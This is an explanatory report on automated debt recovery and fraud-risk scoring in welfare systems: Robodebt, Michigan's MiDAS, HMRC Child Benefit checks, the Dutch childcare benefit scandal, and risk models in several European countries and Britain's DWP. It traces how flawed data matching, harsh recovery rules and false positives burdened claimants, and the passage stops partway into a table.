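An agency that demands money back would ordinarily have to show that the person owes it. Under Robodebt, a mismatch between two databases was enough to start the process, and if the claimant could not disprove the discrepancy, the agency calculated a debt by averaging their income. In practice, this shifted the burden of proof to claimants, although no law had told them to keep their payslips in case the government later asked for them.

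Section 192 of the social security administration law let the department require other people, including employers, to produce relevant records, so it did not need to rely on claimants. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up review, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, includes the official policy on using that power. An employer's payroll system would normally hold the fortnightly figures missing from the tax record, and an employer would find them more easily than a former casual worker searching through old emails.

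But each request would have taken an official's time, and at 20,000 notices a week the cost would have been considerable. Asking the claimant instead cost the department almost nothing. The projected savings therefore depended partly on unpaid work by people on low incomes, and on how many of them failed to do it.

Centrelink insisted on payslips because its tax data was inconclusive, while Universal Credit officials refused to look at Amy's. In both countries, claimants suffered the consequences of flaws in official records, even though they had the least control over those records.

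### The scale of the debts, and the compensation

ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that evidence in court showed the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.76 billion of debts against about 433,000 people. That is roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered at least A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers. RNZ puts the total number of people affected at more than half a million. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones or by how much. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging.

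Refunds returned what people had paid, but compensation for the experience took much longer. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million. The group had about 648,000 members, almost a third of whom were to receive nothing, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021). The settlement came to about A$260 for each of the others before legal costs.

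The case was reopened after evidence emerged at the Royal Commission about what ministers and officials had known. The court set aside the first settlement, and Beach (2026) approved a new one on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It provides A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, on top of the earlier A$112 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 per person. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

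Even compensation can create new paperwork if a benefit agency counts it as income. The government therefore promised legislation in September 2026 to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that people should receive the money before the end of the year. The company that financed the lawsuit had meanwhile gone to the appeal court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

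### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and used software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013, compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread those wages evenly over the quarter's weeks, the same mistake as Robodebt's but over a shorter period. Someone who had worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February could then appear to have been earning while on benefits.

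When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information. The agency often posted the questionnaire to an online account that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. If the claimant didn't reply, or the system classed her answer as unsatisfactory, it could record a finding of fraud without an official looking at the case.

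People found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and 12% interest. With the maximum penalty, an alleged overpayment of US$2,000 became a debt of US$10,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when their refund did not arrive.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. It found that 93% of an initial group of 22,427 were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed about 40,000 findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 85% of them. It also reversed 44% of some 22,600 findings in which staff had taken part. The error rate was much lower when staff had taken part, but it was still high. The easier cases may not have been divided evenly between the two groups. Reversing a fraud finding doesn't prove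 that a claimant had been paid correctly, because an honest mistake can still produce an overpayment.

Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state of Michigan had taken, brought a class action with others. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, which includes fair notice and a chance to respond before the government takes someone's property. The state agreed that October to settle for US$20 million, covering about 3,000 people, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024.

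### Airline records and Child Benefit

HMRC told the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, that it did not use automated decision-making to suspend or end Child Benefit. Staff opened each enquiry and judged the evidence, but they worked from a list supplied by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which had compared claimants' details with airline data to find those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

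Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the data include people who booked a flight and never boarded. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving the country. The early matching also left out ferries and the Channel Tunnel, so someone who flew out and came home by sea could look like an emigrant. HMRC knew the data could not establish where a person lived.

In a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC therefore added a check before contacting anyone. Experienced staff searched its payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain. Universal Credit uses the same kind of employer data to calculate awards. The check removed 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC suspended payments in the other 3,656 cases and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million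 of incorrect payments. These results made a strong case for using the travel data.

The experienced staff were not available in time for the wider rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry. It also wrote a longer form for people who had travelled to most European countries. The Home Office's matching now covered five years of travel instead of one, but HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC suspected some parents of having emigrated before the child in question was born.

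By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It stopped the money when it sent the letter, and gave people a month to reply. The European form had 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. HMRC also wanted travel tickets, three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor. A parent who had never boarded the plane had no return ticket to send. GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* reports that one mother missed her flight because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible people.

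Northern Ireland had particular trouble, because residents could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border. Of the 826 claimants there who received an enquiry, 744 turned out to be eligible.

Complaints in the press and from members of Parliament made HMRC change its approach within two to four weeks. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the payroll check and ran that check on the open cases. By mid-November the check had restored 5,327 payments automatically. More than a fifth of the claimants had therefore lost their benefit while HMRC held evidence in their favour. Others could now confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

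The proportion of mistaken suspensions depends on when cases are counted. Early reports that about 70% of suspended claimants were eligible reflected the cases that closed first, and eligible people had more reason to reply quickly. As of 27 July 2026, about 14,400 claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not, according to a letter from HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). HMRC estimated that the exercise had saved £60 million, but it had assumed savings of £128 million for the first year.

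Both figures are somewhat uncertain. HMRC lowered its standard of evidence by accepting confirmation by telephone, so it may have cleared some people who had moved. It also ended payments to anyone who did not reply. The published results do not count these people separately, so the 9,300 claimants listed as ineligible in July must include some about whom HMRC learned nothing new. That number had fallen from 9,600 in March, as some people successfully challenged their decisions.

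HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now checks payroll first, asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and keeps paying for at least a month while the claimant replies. By late July it had closed about 650 of nearly 4,100 new enquiries and found the claimant ineligible in almost half of those. The closed cases are few and perhaps unrepresentative, but they give no sign that paying people during an enquiry makes the checks less effective.

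### Incomplete data, silence and the skipped check

In all three schemes, the agency had accurate information about something close to what it needed to know. Annual income does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and quarterly wages do not show what they earned in a particular week. A flight booking is even weaker evidence of where a family lives. These records were useful for deciding which claims to check, but the harm began when agencies acted on mismatches before anyone had explained them.

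The agencies then gave too much weight to a missing reply. People who have emigrated are probably less likely to answer a letter about Child Benefit, so a missing reply gives HMRC some evidence that they have left. It is much weaker evidence about a former claimant who has moved house, stopped using an online account, or received a letter that doesn't explain what she is accused of. The Michigan reviews give the clearest measure of the risk, since they did not uphold most of the automated fraud findings.

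Centrelink could have asked employers for fortnightly pay figures, Michigan's officials could have read the file before alleging fraud, and HMRC could have searched its own payroll records, as it had done in the pilot. Each agency skipped or postponed these checks, so claimants had to answer questionnaires and provide payslips and doctors' letters instead.

HMRC forecast a return of about £14 for every £1 it spent on checking, well above the £3 that the British government normally expects from such work. This calculation leaves out the time that eligible parents spend gathering evidence and the weeks they go without the money. Because success is usually measured this way, an agency can appear more efficient by giving parents more of the work, which makes doing so attractive.

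## How did the Dutch childcare benefit scandal happen?

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Several rules and systems contributed, whereas in Michigan a single program made most of the false accusations. A strict recovery rule turned small mistakes into huge debts, and parents labelled as fraudsters could not repay in instalments. The office used a risk model to choose whom to check, and departments shared suspicions of fraud through a database. A parliamentary inquiry found that the wrongful demands ran from 2004 to 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

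### Advances on an estimate

Dutch parents pay a childcare provider in full and claim part of the cost back from the tax office. *‘Unprecedented injustice’* (Hummel, Yerkes and Bal, 2023) describes the procedure. To qualify, parents must be working, studying, on a return-to-work programme, or unemployed for less than three months. They apply online, giving the provider's hourly rate and their estimated income for the year. The tax office pays an advance based on expected income and hours of care. One to three years after the tax year ends, it checks the actual figures and settles the difference.

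The benefit covers at least a third of the cost of childcare, and up to 96% for people on the lowest incomes. A single mother who pays €1,000 a month for daycare and qualifies for the 96% rate receives €11,520 a year and pays the other €480 herself. If she earns more than she expected and her rate falls to 90%, she has to repay €720, even though she did nothing wrong and had to guess her income. The older British tax credits could leave people in debt in the same way.

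A parent's first burden is a learning cost. She has to understand the website, estimate a year's income and know which changes to report. Hummel and colleagues cite research that found more than half of people in the Netherlands aged 12 to 74 have trouble using a computer to find information and solve everyday problems. They criticise a 2020 parliamentary report on the scandal for ignoring the online application, even though the law made parents responsible for its accuracy.

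### From a small gap to a ruinous debt

The tax office used a risk model to choose applications for closer checks, and nationality was one of its inputs. In *System failure in the digital welfare state*, Bouwmeester (2023) estimates that the resulting anti-fraud policy wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds. The tax office also admitted to giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

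If the model selects the mother's application, she has to find contracts, invoices and bank statements from years ago, and she may not know why officials want them.

Suppose a mother whose benefit covers 96% of her €12,000 annual daycare bill can't prove one €80 payment. A proportionate correction would reclaim 96% of that payment, or €76.80. But the tax office often demanded the whole year's benefit over a small defect, which for her would be €11,520. If officials find a similar gap in each of three years, she owes €34,560, all of which she has already passed on to the daycare centre. A better-off family with the same daycare bill and a one-third subsidy would owe €4,000 a year. Full repayment therefore hit poor parents hardest, because they had received the largest subsidies.

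The Brussels Times' *Political overshooting in the Dutch polder* blames the scandal on the lack of a hardship clause, which might have let officials treat an honest mistake differently from fraud. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving this "all or nothing" approach.

Parents with large debts could normally ask for a payment plan that suited their income, but not after a finding of "intent or gross negligence". For example, a mother told to repay €34,560 within two years would have to find €1,440 a month. She would also have to pay the full €1,000 for daycare, because parents accused of fraud could not receive their current benefit while they waited for a decision or an appeal. If she gave up her job because she couldn't afford childcare, she would stop qualifying for the benefit after three months. The burden would be mainly financial, but she would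 also live with the fear of losing her home and the shame of being called a fraudster.

An official may flag a claimant in a database that other departments use. If she doesn't know about the entry, she can't dispute it, even if she understands the benefit rules well.

Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports a judgment by the district court in The Hague on 25 November 2026. The tax office had reclaimed large sums from a mother for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, partly by deducting money from her rent, healthcare and child benefits. The court found that the recoveries had snowballed until the family was in serious financial distress.

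### Signals, lists and a checkbox

Engineers who study accidents in aviation or chemical plants often find that each part worked roughly as intended and the accident came from how the parts interacted. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applies one of these engineers' methods, systems theoretic process analysis, to the Dutch tax office. The method sets out who controls what in an organisation, what information each controller receives, and how a control action can cause harm. The paper identifies three mechanisms, all well-known safety problems.

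The first was uncoordinated control of the fraud signals. Several divisions could add and change entries in the central database, but each followed its own standards. One division might have entered an anonymous tip and another the result of a full investigation. Caseworkers could not tell who had recorded a signal, changed it or acted on it, so they had trouble judging how much weight to give it. The quality of the data declined as each division changed its own procedures.

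The second mechanism was a feedback loop. The tax office kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a parent was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about her and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the tax office also used data from the list to train and test those models.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each include 50 people with errors in their claims. Officials check 400 parents in the first group and find 20 with errors. They check 100 in the second and find five. If a programmer trains a model on those results and counts every unchecked claim as correct, the model will rate the first group as four times as risky. Officials will then check that group even more, and the new results will seem to confirm the model.

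The Dutch list may have been worse than this, because it recorded suspicions as well as proven errors. People stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years, according to a 2021 study by the accounting firm PwC that Enbergs and colleagues cite. Dutch children usually start school at four, so a parent could remain under suspicion for longer than her child was in daycare.

The third mechanism was a misunderstanding about a checkbox called "1x1". Staff ticked it by default, before anyone had assessed the case, for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. It meant that the case needed further assessment, but staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and thought it meant proven fraud. Parents could therefore be treated as having no right to a personal payment plan, even though nobody had found that they committed fraud.

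The analysis explains how harm could occur without anyone intending it, but it does not show how many parents each mechanism affected. *Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024), the longer version of the analysis, finds that the tax office was broadly unable to notice when its system was in a dangerous state or to return it to a safe one.

### The digital cage

Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak's 2018 paper, *The digital cage*, had already described people trapped by government records in a different system, the Dutch civil registry, which supplies personal data to many other agencies. NLUUG's summary of a talk by Widlak, also titled *The Digital Cage*, gives the example of Esther, a model citizen who travels abroad too often for work. She loses almost everything that depends on her registration, from her parking permit to her right to vote. This can happen without any agency making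 a mistake in its own work, because each one relies on the registry.

Nouws (2022) defines a digital cage as the rigidity of algorithms and information systems that leads to "automation creating its own reality". An ordinary database entry can cause Esther's situation, even without a risk model, if other agencies treat the entry as fact and she cannot get it corrected everywhere.

In *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, a study of childcare benefit, Peeters and Widlak (2023) argue that administrative burdens are not always a deliberate way to discourage claims. They argue that when organisations exchange data and analyse it with algorithms, an agency can lose track of the reasons for its own decisions. An official who doesn't know why the system marked a parent as suspicious can't explain the decision to her or tell whether it is wrong.

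The term "infrastructure-level bureaucracy" extends Bovens and Zouridis's idea of system-level bureaucracy, in which the designers of one agency's software held power. When several organisations share data, there may be no single designer who understands the whole process.

The "1x1" checkbox illustrates this argument well. The collectors misunderstood what the mark meant and acted on it, and the parent had no way to find out that she had been refused because of their mistake.

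### Law, politics and discrimination

Other writers put more of the blame on the law. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) points to the 2014 Fraud Act, which imposed heavy penalties even when an administrative error had caused the overpayment. The act was aimed mainly at people on unemployment, disability and social assistance benefits, but a change in childcare benefit extended it to nearly all parents who used childcare. The paper argues that the scandal came from routinely applying policies that politicians and officials widely supported, and that it became a political crisis once those policies hurt people the public considered deserving.

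Political pressure also contributed to the scandal. In 2013, newspapers reported that Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands to register as residents and claim benefits. The inquiry found that the press had exaggerated the story, and that the uproar was one reason the tax office became more aggressive. An interviewee in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) argues that the minister should have accepted that some fraud is inevitable. The interviewee also says that administrative bodies had resisted the hard political line from the start.

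According to the inquiry, parents had been receiving demands to repay their entire benefit since 2004, so neither the Bulgarian affair nor the 2014 act can have started the scandal. These later events may have made the practice harsher or more common.

Jacobin's *The Dutch Government's Benefits Scandal Is Rooted in Stigma Against Welfare Recipients* (2021) blames racist attitudes towards people on benefits. The evidence of discrimination is strong. The inquiry found that several government services had registered nationality as a risk factor, in breach of equal treatment rules. But discrimination mostly explains who came under suspicion, not why an €80 gap in someone's records could produce a debt of €34,560.

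The recovery rule explains why the debts were ruinous. Under proportionate recovery, the mother in the example would have owed about €230 for all three years, which would not have ruined her even if a badly biased model had flagged her file. Under full recovery, she would have owed €34,560 even if no software had been involved and an official had happened to check her file.

The linked data systems better explain why parents found it so hard to clear their names, and why collectors could refuse a payment plan based on a checkbox. Peeters and Widlak are therefore right that deliberate deterrence was only part of the cause. Some of the harshness was deliberate, though. A letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), lists five signs the finance ministry now uses to decide whether officials were biased against a parent. The signs are that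 officials stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case, demanded too many documents, ran a "zero tolerance" investigation, failed to ask again when information was missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Most of these were choices about how to treat a parent after the tax office had selected her.

### How many parents, and how much they owed

Early estimates of the number of affected families ranged from 20,000 to 26,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

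The debts ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of euros. The Brussels Times mentions single mothers on welfare who owed more than €50,000. Some parents lost their jobs or homes, and social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families, though that number doesn't show how many were removed because of the debts. The government had promised to review the files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now.

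The number of victims is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) says NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. If NRC is right, fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims, which is close to the early estimates.

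Part of the dispute is about missing replies. The tax office had stopped some parents' benefit because they hadn't answered its letters. Years later it could not show that it had sent those letters, which could count in a parent's favour. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister (state secretary) in charge of compensation, rejected NRC's account. She wrote that the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded. That is a fair objection to using the records as proof, but it doesn't show that NRC's number is wrong. The only way to find out would be to reassess everyone. Palmen has refused to do this because it would distress parents and delay the remaining payments.

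Requiring little proof from parents spared them work, but it also meant that some were wrongly recognised as victims. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, which delayed help for real victims. A stricter test would also have harmed some parents. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, did not pass a quick first check and qualified only after a fuller assessment in which they could tell their story.

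### Claiming compensation

Recognised parents receive at least €30,000. Their compensation includes the money wrongly reclaimed, plus 25% of it for material damage. They also receive €500 for distress for every half-year, or about €83 a month, between the first adverse notice and the final assessment. If the mother in the example waited ten years, she would receive €53,200 before any interest: her €34,560 back, €8,640 for material damage and €10,000 for distress.

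The average award is about €40,400, and about 60% of recognised parents received €30,000. Payments totalled more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). For parents whose debt problems began during the scandal, the state has also cancelled 98% of public debts and paid off 97% of arrears on private debts, according to government answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen.

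Almost all of these initial assessments are finished. But by the end of 2025, parents and other applicants had lodged 19,903 objections to decisions under the various schemes, and about 8,700 were still open. The compensation agency accepted, at least in part, 37% of the objections it ruled on. Many others ended in a settlement or a withdrawal.

The slowest part is compensation for further damage, such as lost income or the loss of a home. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had applied, and the ministry expected about 26,000 in total. Under the original procedure, a committee calculated each parent's actual losses. The ministry estimated that finishing this way would take another ten to twenty years, so it asked parents to choose between two faster routes. They can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, or enter their losses on a government website called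 MijnHerstel.

MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Yet four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Some may prefer to talk to a person, and parents may understandably be reluctant to trust another government website.

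In September, SGH was closing about 300 cases a month. It needed to close at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027. In July it had about 7,250 requests, which would take two years to close at the September rate even if nobody else applied. A thousand parents had registered with SGH but taken no further step. Palmen wants to speed up the process, but has warned that this may require more from parents and their lawyers.

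Both routes use standard amounts. A parent who lost more can ask for an individual calculation, but she then has to provide evidence that the benefit problems caused her losses and of how large they were. The mother in the example might have to document why she left a job ten years ago. Parents faced a similar burden at the start of the scandal, when the tax office demanded old paperwork from them.

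Legal deadlines have not protected parents from delay. On 3 June 2026, the Council of State concluded that fining the government for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen acknowledged that the compensation system had broken the law because it was too small to help so many parents on time. *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a bill to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available.

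The family in the court case in The Hague is still waiting too. The state had already compensated the mother, and her children had received a payment under a separate scheme, but the children sued for the damage the debts had done to their own lives. The court held the state liable because officials should have considered the children's interests when they kept reclaiming money from the household. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that other children could not rely on the ruling. It did not yet have enough information to decide what damage the children had suffered, so it planned another hearing and urged both sides to settle.

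## What does it cost claimants when a model picks whom to investigate?

The Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which parents had to justify their claims. Other agencies score claimants in much the same way, and even a good model leads them to investigate many people who have done nothing wrong. The burden on those people depends on how often this happens and what the agency does to them next.

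### From old cases to a list

Programmers start with claims that officials have already investigated. Each has a label, "irregular" or "correct", and features, which are facts the agency held before the investigation, such as the claimant's rent or number of recent addresses. Training software finds patterns in these cases and turns them into a formula that gives each new claim a score, often between 0 and 1. The agency sets a threshold, and claims that score above it go on a list for investigators. A lower threshold catches more irregular claims but also puts more correct ones on the list.

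The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of this kind on requests for advances, which support new Universal Credit claimants until their first payment. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. It was trained on the outcomes of earlier requests.

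The outcomes of past investigations are a poor sample of fraud in general. Officials pick cases because of tip-offs, old rules or hunches, and a model trained on their files learns those choices, as the Dutch models could have done from the monitoring list. A type of fraud that investigators never look for doesn't enter the data.

The labels can also be wrong. A cleaner who misunderstands which earnings to report and one who hides a second job may both be overpaid and get the same label. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if a caseworker then refuses to pay. A genuine applicant who couldn't find the right document could therefore be counted as a fraudster. The department feeds the results of these reviews back into the model.

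Checking some claims at random gives a department some idea of what its model misses. DWP sends caseworkers a mixture of requests that the model rates as high risk and others from a control group. It removes the scores and doesn't tell staff that a model made the referral, so caseworkers can't simply defer to a high score.

### Why most flagged claims can be correct

Suppose an agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 3,000 are irregular. Its model catches 60% of the irregular claims and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

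irregular claims flagged = 60% × 3,000 = 1,800

correct claims flagged = 5% × 97,000 = 4,850

Investigators receive 6,650 claims, and about 73% of them are correct. Even a 5% error rate flags this many correct claims because they outnumber irregular ones by more than thirty to one. The model also misses 1,200 irregular claims.

The same numbers are a good argument for targeting. If officials checked 6,650 claims at random, they would find only about 200 irregular ones. To find 1,800, they would have to check 60,000 claims, of which 58,200 would be correct. With the model, they find the same number while checking 4,850 correct claims, over 53,000 fewer than with random checks.

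The result depends heavily on how common irregular claims are. If 24,000 of the 100,000 claims were irregular, the same model would flag 14,400 of them and 3,800 correct claims, so only about 21% of the people investigated would have correct claims. An agency that reports only how much better its model is than chance leaves out how often a flag is right, which is what a flagged person most needs to know.

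### What happens after a flag

The 4,850 people with correct claims might never learn that the software flagged them. They lose nothing if an official resolves their cases using only records the agency already holds, as HMRC staff did in the Child Benefit pilot.

A request for documents takes more of claimants' time. If 4,850 people each need three hours to find, copy and explain their papers, the total is 14,550 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A home visit may take less time, but a stranger inspects the bedrooms to see who lives there, and the burden is mostly psychological.

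Suspending payments does the most damage. If the agency withholds £900 for a month from each wrongly flagged claimant, together they go without nearly £4.4 million they were entitled to. Most will get the money back, but by then some will have missed rent or borrowed. The model's error rate is the same whatever the agency does after a flag, so officials can reduce the harm of false positives by changing their response, without improving the model.

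The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to pause Universal Credit claims flagged by its software while officials investigated them. Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told a committee of MPs that the department had stopped doing this routinely after "feedback from claimants and elected representatives", according to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Staff can still suspend claims for other reasons. Jamie Thunder of the charity Z2K told the Big Issue that a suspension by the department's review team can last for months.

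### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outsiders can seldom test a fraud model because agencies fear that publishing one would help fraudsters. Rotterdam's model is an exception because journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained it and the data behind it, and published their reconstruction in 2023. The city used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank roughly 30,000 people on social assistance, based on 315 pieces of information about each person. Programmers trained it on more than 12,000 past investigations, with labels that did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes.

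When the journalists changed one characteristic at a time, the score rose for women, parents, young people and those who spoke poor Dutch. Some of the inputs were caseworkers' impressions. The software recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment in certain fields, so a compliment counted the same as a criticism. The model did little better than chance at picking out the cases that investigators had found to be irregular, yet people it ranked near the top could face home visits and demands for bank statements. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's own auditors criticised it.

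Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that scored new applications for social assistance. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, limited it to 15 features, and left out gender, age and nationality. They trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and reported on it in 2025.

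The first version of the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch people, even though it had no field for nationality, which other features can indirectly reveal. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap on the historical data almost disappeared.

In the spring of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than the existing process did and was no better at finding applications with errors. The city ended the project that November, having spent about half a million euros.

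The developers had adjusted the model to fit a set of old investigations, but live applicants differed from the people in those files. Reweighting that balances a model's mistakes on one dataset may not balance them on another. Smart Check failed both because it was biased and because it had no gain in accuracy to offset its wrongful flags. The city could learn this only because it ran the pilot alongside its ordinary process and published the comparison.

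### Sweden and France

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to score parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data on about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked some of them at random, which helps show how common errors are among people the model would not have flagged. In 2024 the two outlets reported that the model was more likely to wrongly flag women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

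In Sweden, a high score could lead to an intrusive investigation in which officials could look through a parent's social media, ask schools and banks for information, and interview neighbours. The parent might have little to do, since officials gather the evidence, but a neighbour they interview learns that the agency suspects the parent. The agency suspended the model in 2025, after Sweden's data protection authority began to examine it.

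The French family benefits agency, the CNAF, which covers around half the country's population, has scored households since 2010. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions of the scoring model and found that a low income, unemployment, a home in a deprived neighbourhood and a high rent relative to income all raised a household's score. The agency defended the model by saying that it is meant to find overpayments, whatever their cause, and not to detect fraud.

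That defence is a more honest account of the score, but it also shows who bears the burden. People with unstable incomes have to report changes more often, under more complicated rules, and so make more mistakes. A model that predicts mistakes will therefore select the people for whom the rules are hardest. These claimants then have to prove their circumstances again, on top of the reporting that got them flagged. In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty International, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

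### Britain's model for advances

DWP has used its advances model since May 2022. In 2025 it was the only machine learning model the department had deployed at scale, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year.

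Most applicants get their money on the day they ask for it. If the model scores a request above the threshold, payment waits until a caseworker has reviewed it. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) notes that the applicant then has to find and provide more evidence, and calls this an administrative burden. The median delay was one day for requests that caseworkers approved. Even a delay that short may mean a night without food or heating for someone with no money. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes genuine applicants whom caseworkers refused.

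Before DWP had the model and its other automated checks, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment to get an advance. The department now pays about 1.4 million advances a year. Sparing most of those people a trip to an office greatly reduces the compliance burden, and this is the best argument for the system. Without targeting, the department would demand evidence from everyone.

It is less clear how many genuine applicants are affected. DWP reports that a request flagged by the model is 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as one in a random sample. Staff draw the sample from high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that they take the same fraction of each group, so the sample resembles requests as a whole. If half the sample came from each group, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the high-risk group, and the ratio could not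 exceed two.

On that reading, the model is much weaker than the one in the worked example, where a flagged claim was nine times as likely as a random one to be irregular. DWP estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances in 2024–25, or at most 7.5%. If 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of the model's referrals would be fraudulent and 78% would be genuine. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate measures money rather than requests and leaves out fraud that the department's controls had already stopped.

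Peter Schofield, then DWP's top official, told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, because caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests it had flagged. If they rejected one in five of the flagged requests, the model would also have sent about 28,000 genuine applicants for review over the same period, or about 133,000 if they rejected one in twenty. The transparency record omits the scale of the model's use under an exemption in freedom of information law.

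Schofield argued that better controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. He compared the latest estimate with one of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22, but the ranges overlap, so they don't establish that fraud fell. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) also quotes him acknowledging that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. The department can't compare the savings with the model's cost either, because the auditors found it could not separate that cost from its other spending on data analytics.

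### Who has to prove that a request is genuine

Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal DWP analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP published its next assessment itself, in July 2025. Too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions, so of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, it could test only age. It also tested nationality and two others that the law does not protect.

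The assessment uses one ratio to compare how often the model refers people in two groups, and another to compare how often those referrals are correct.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
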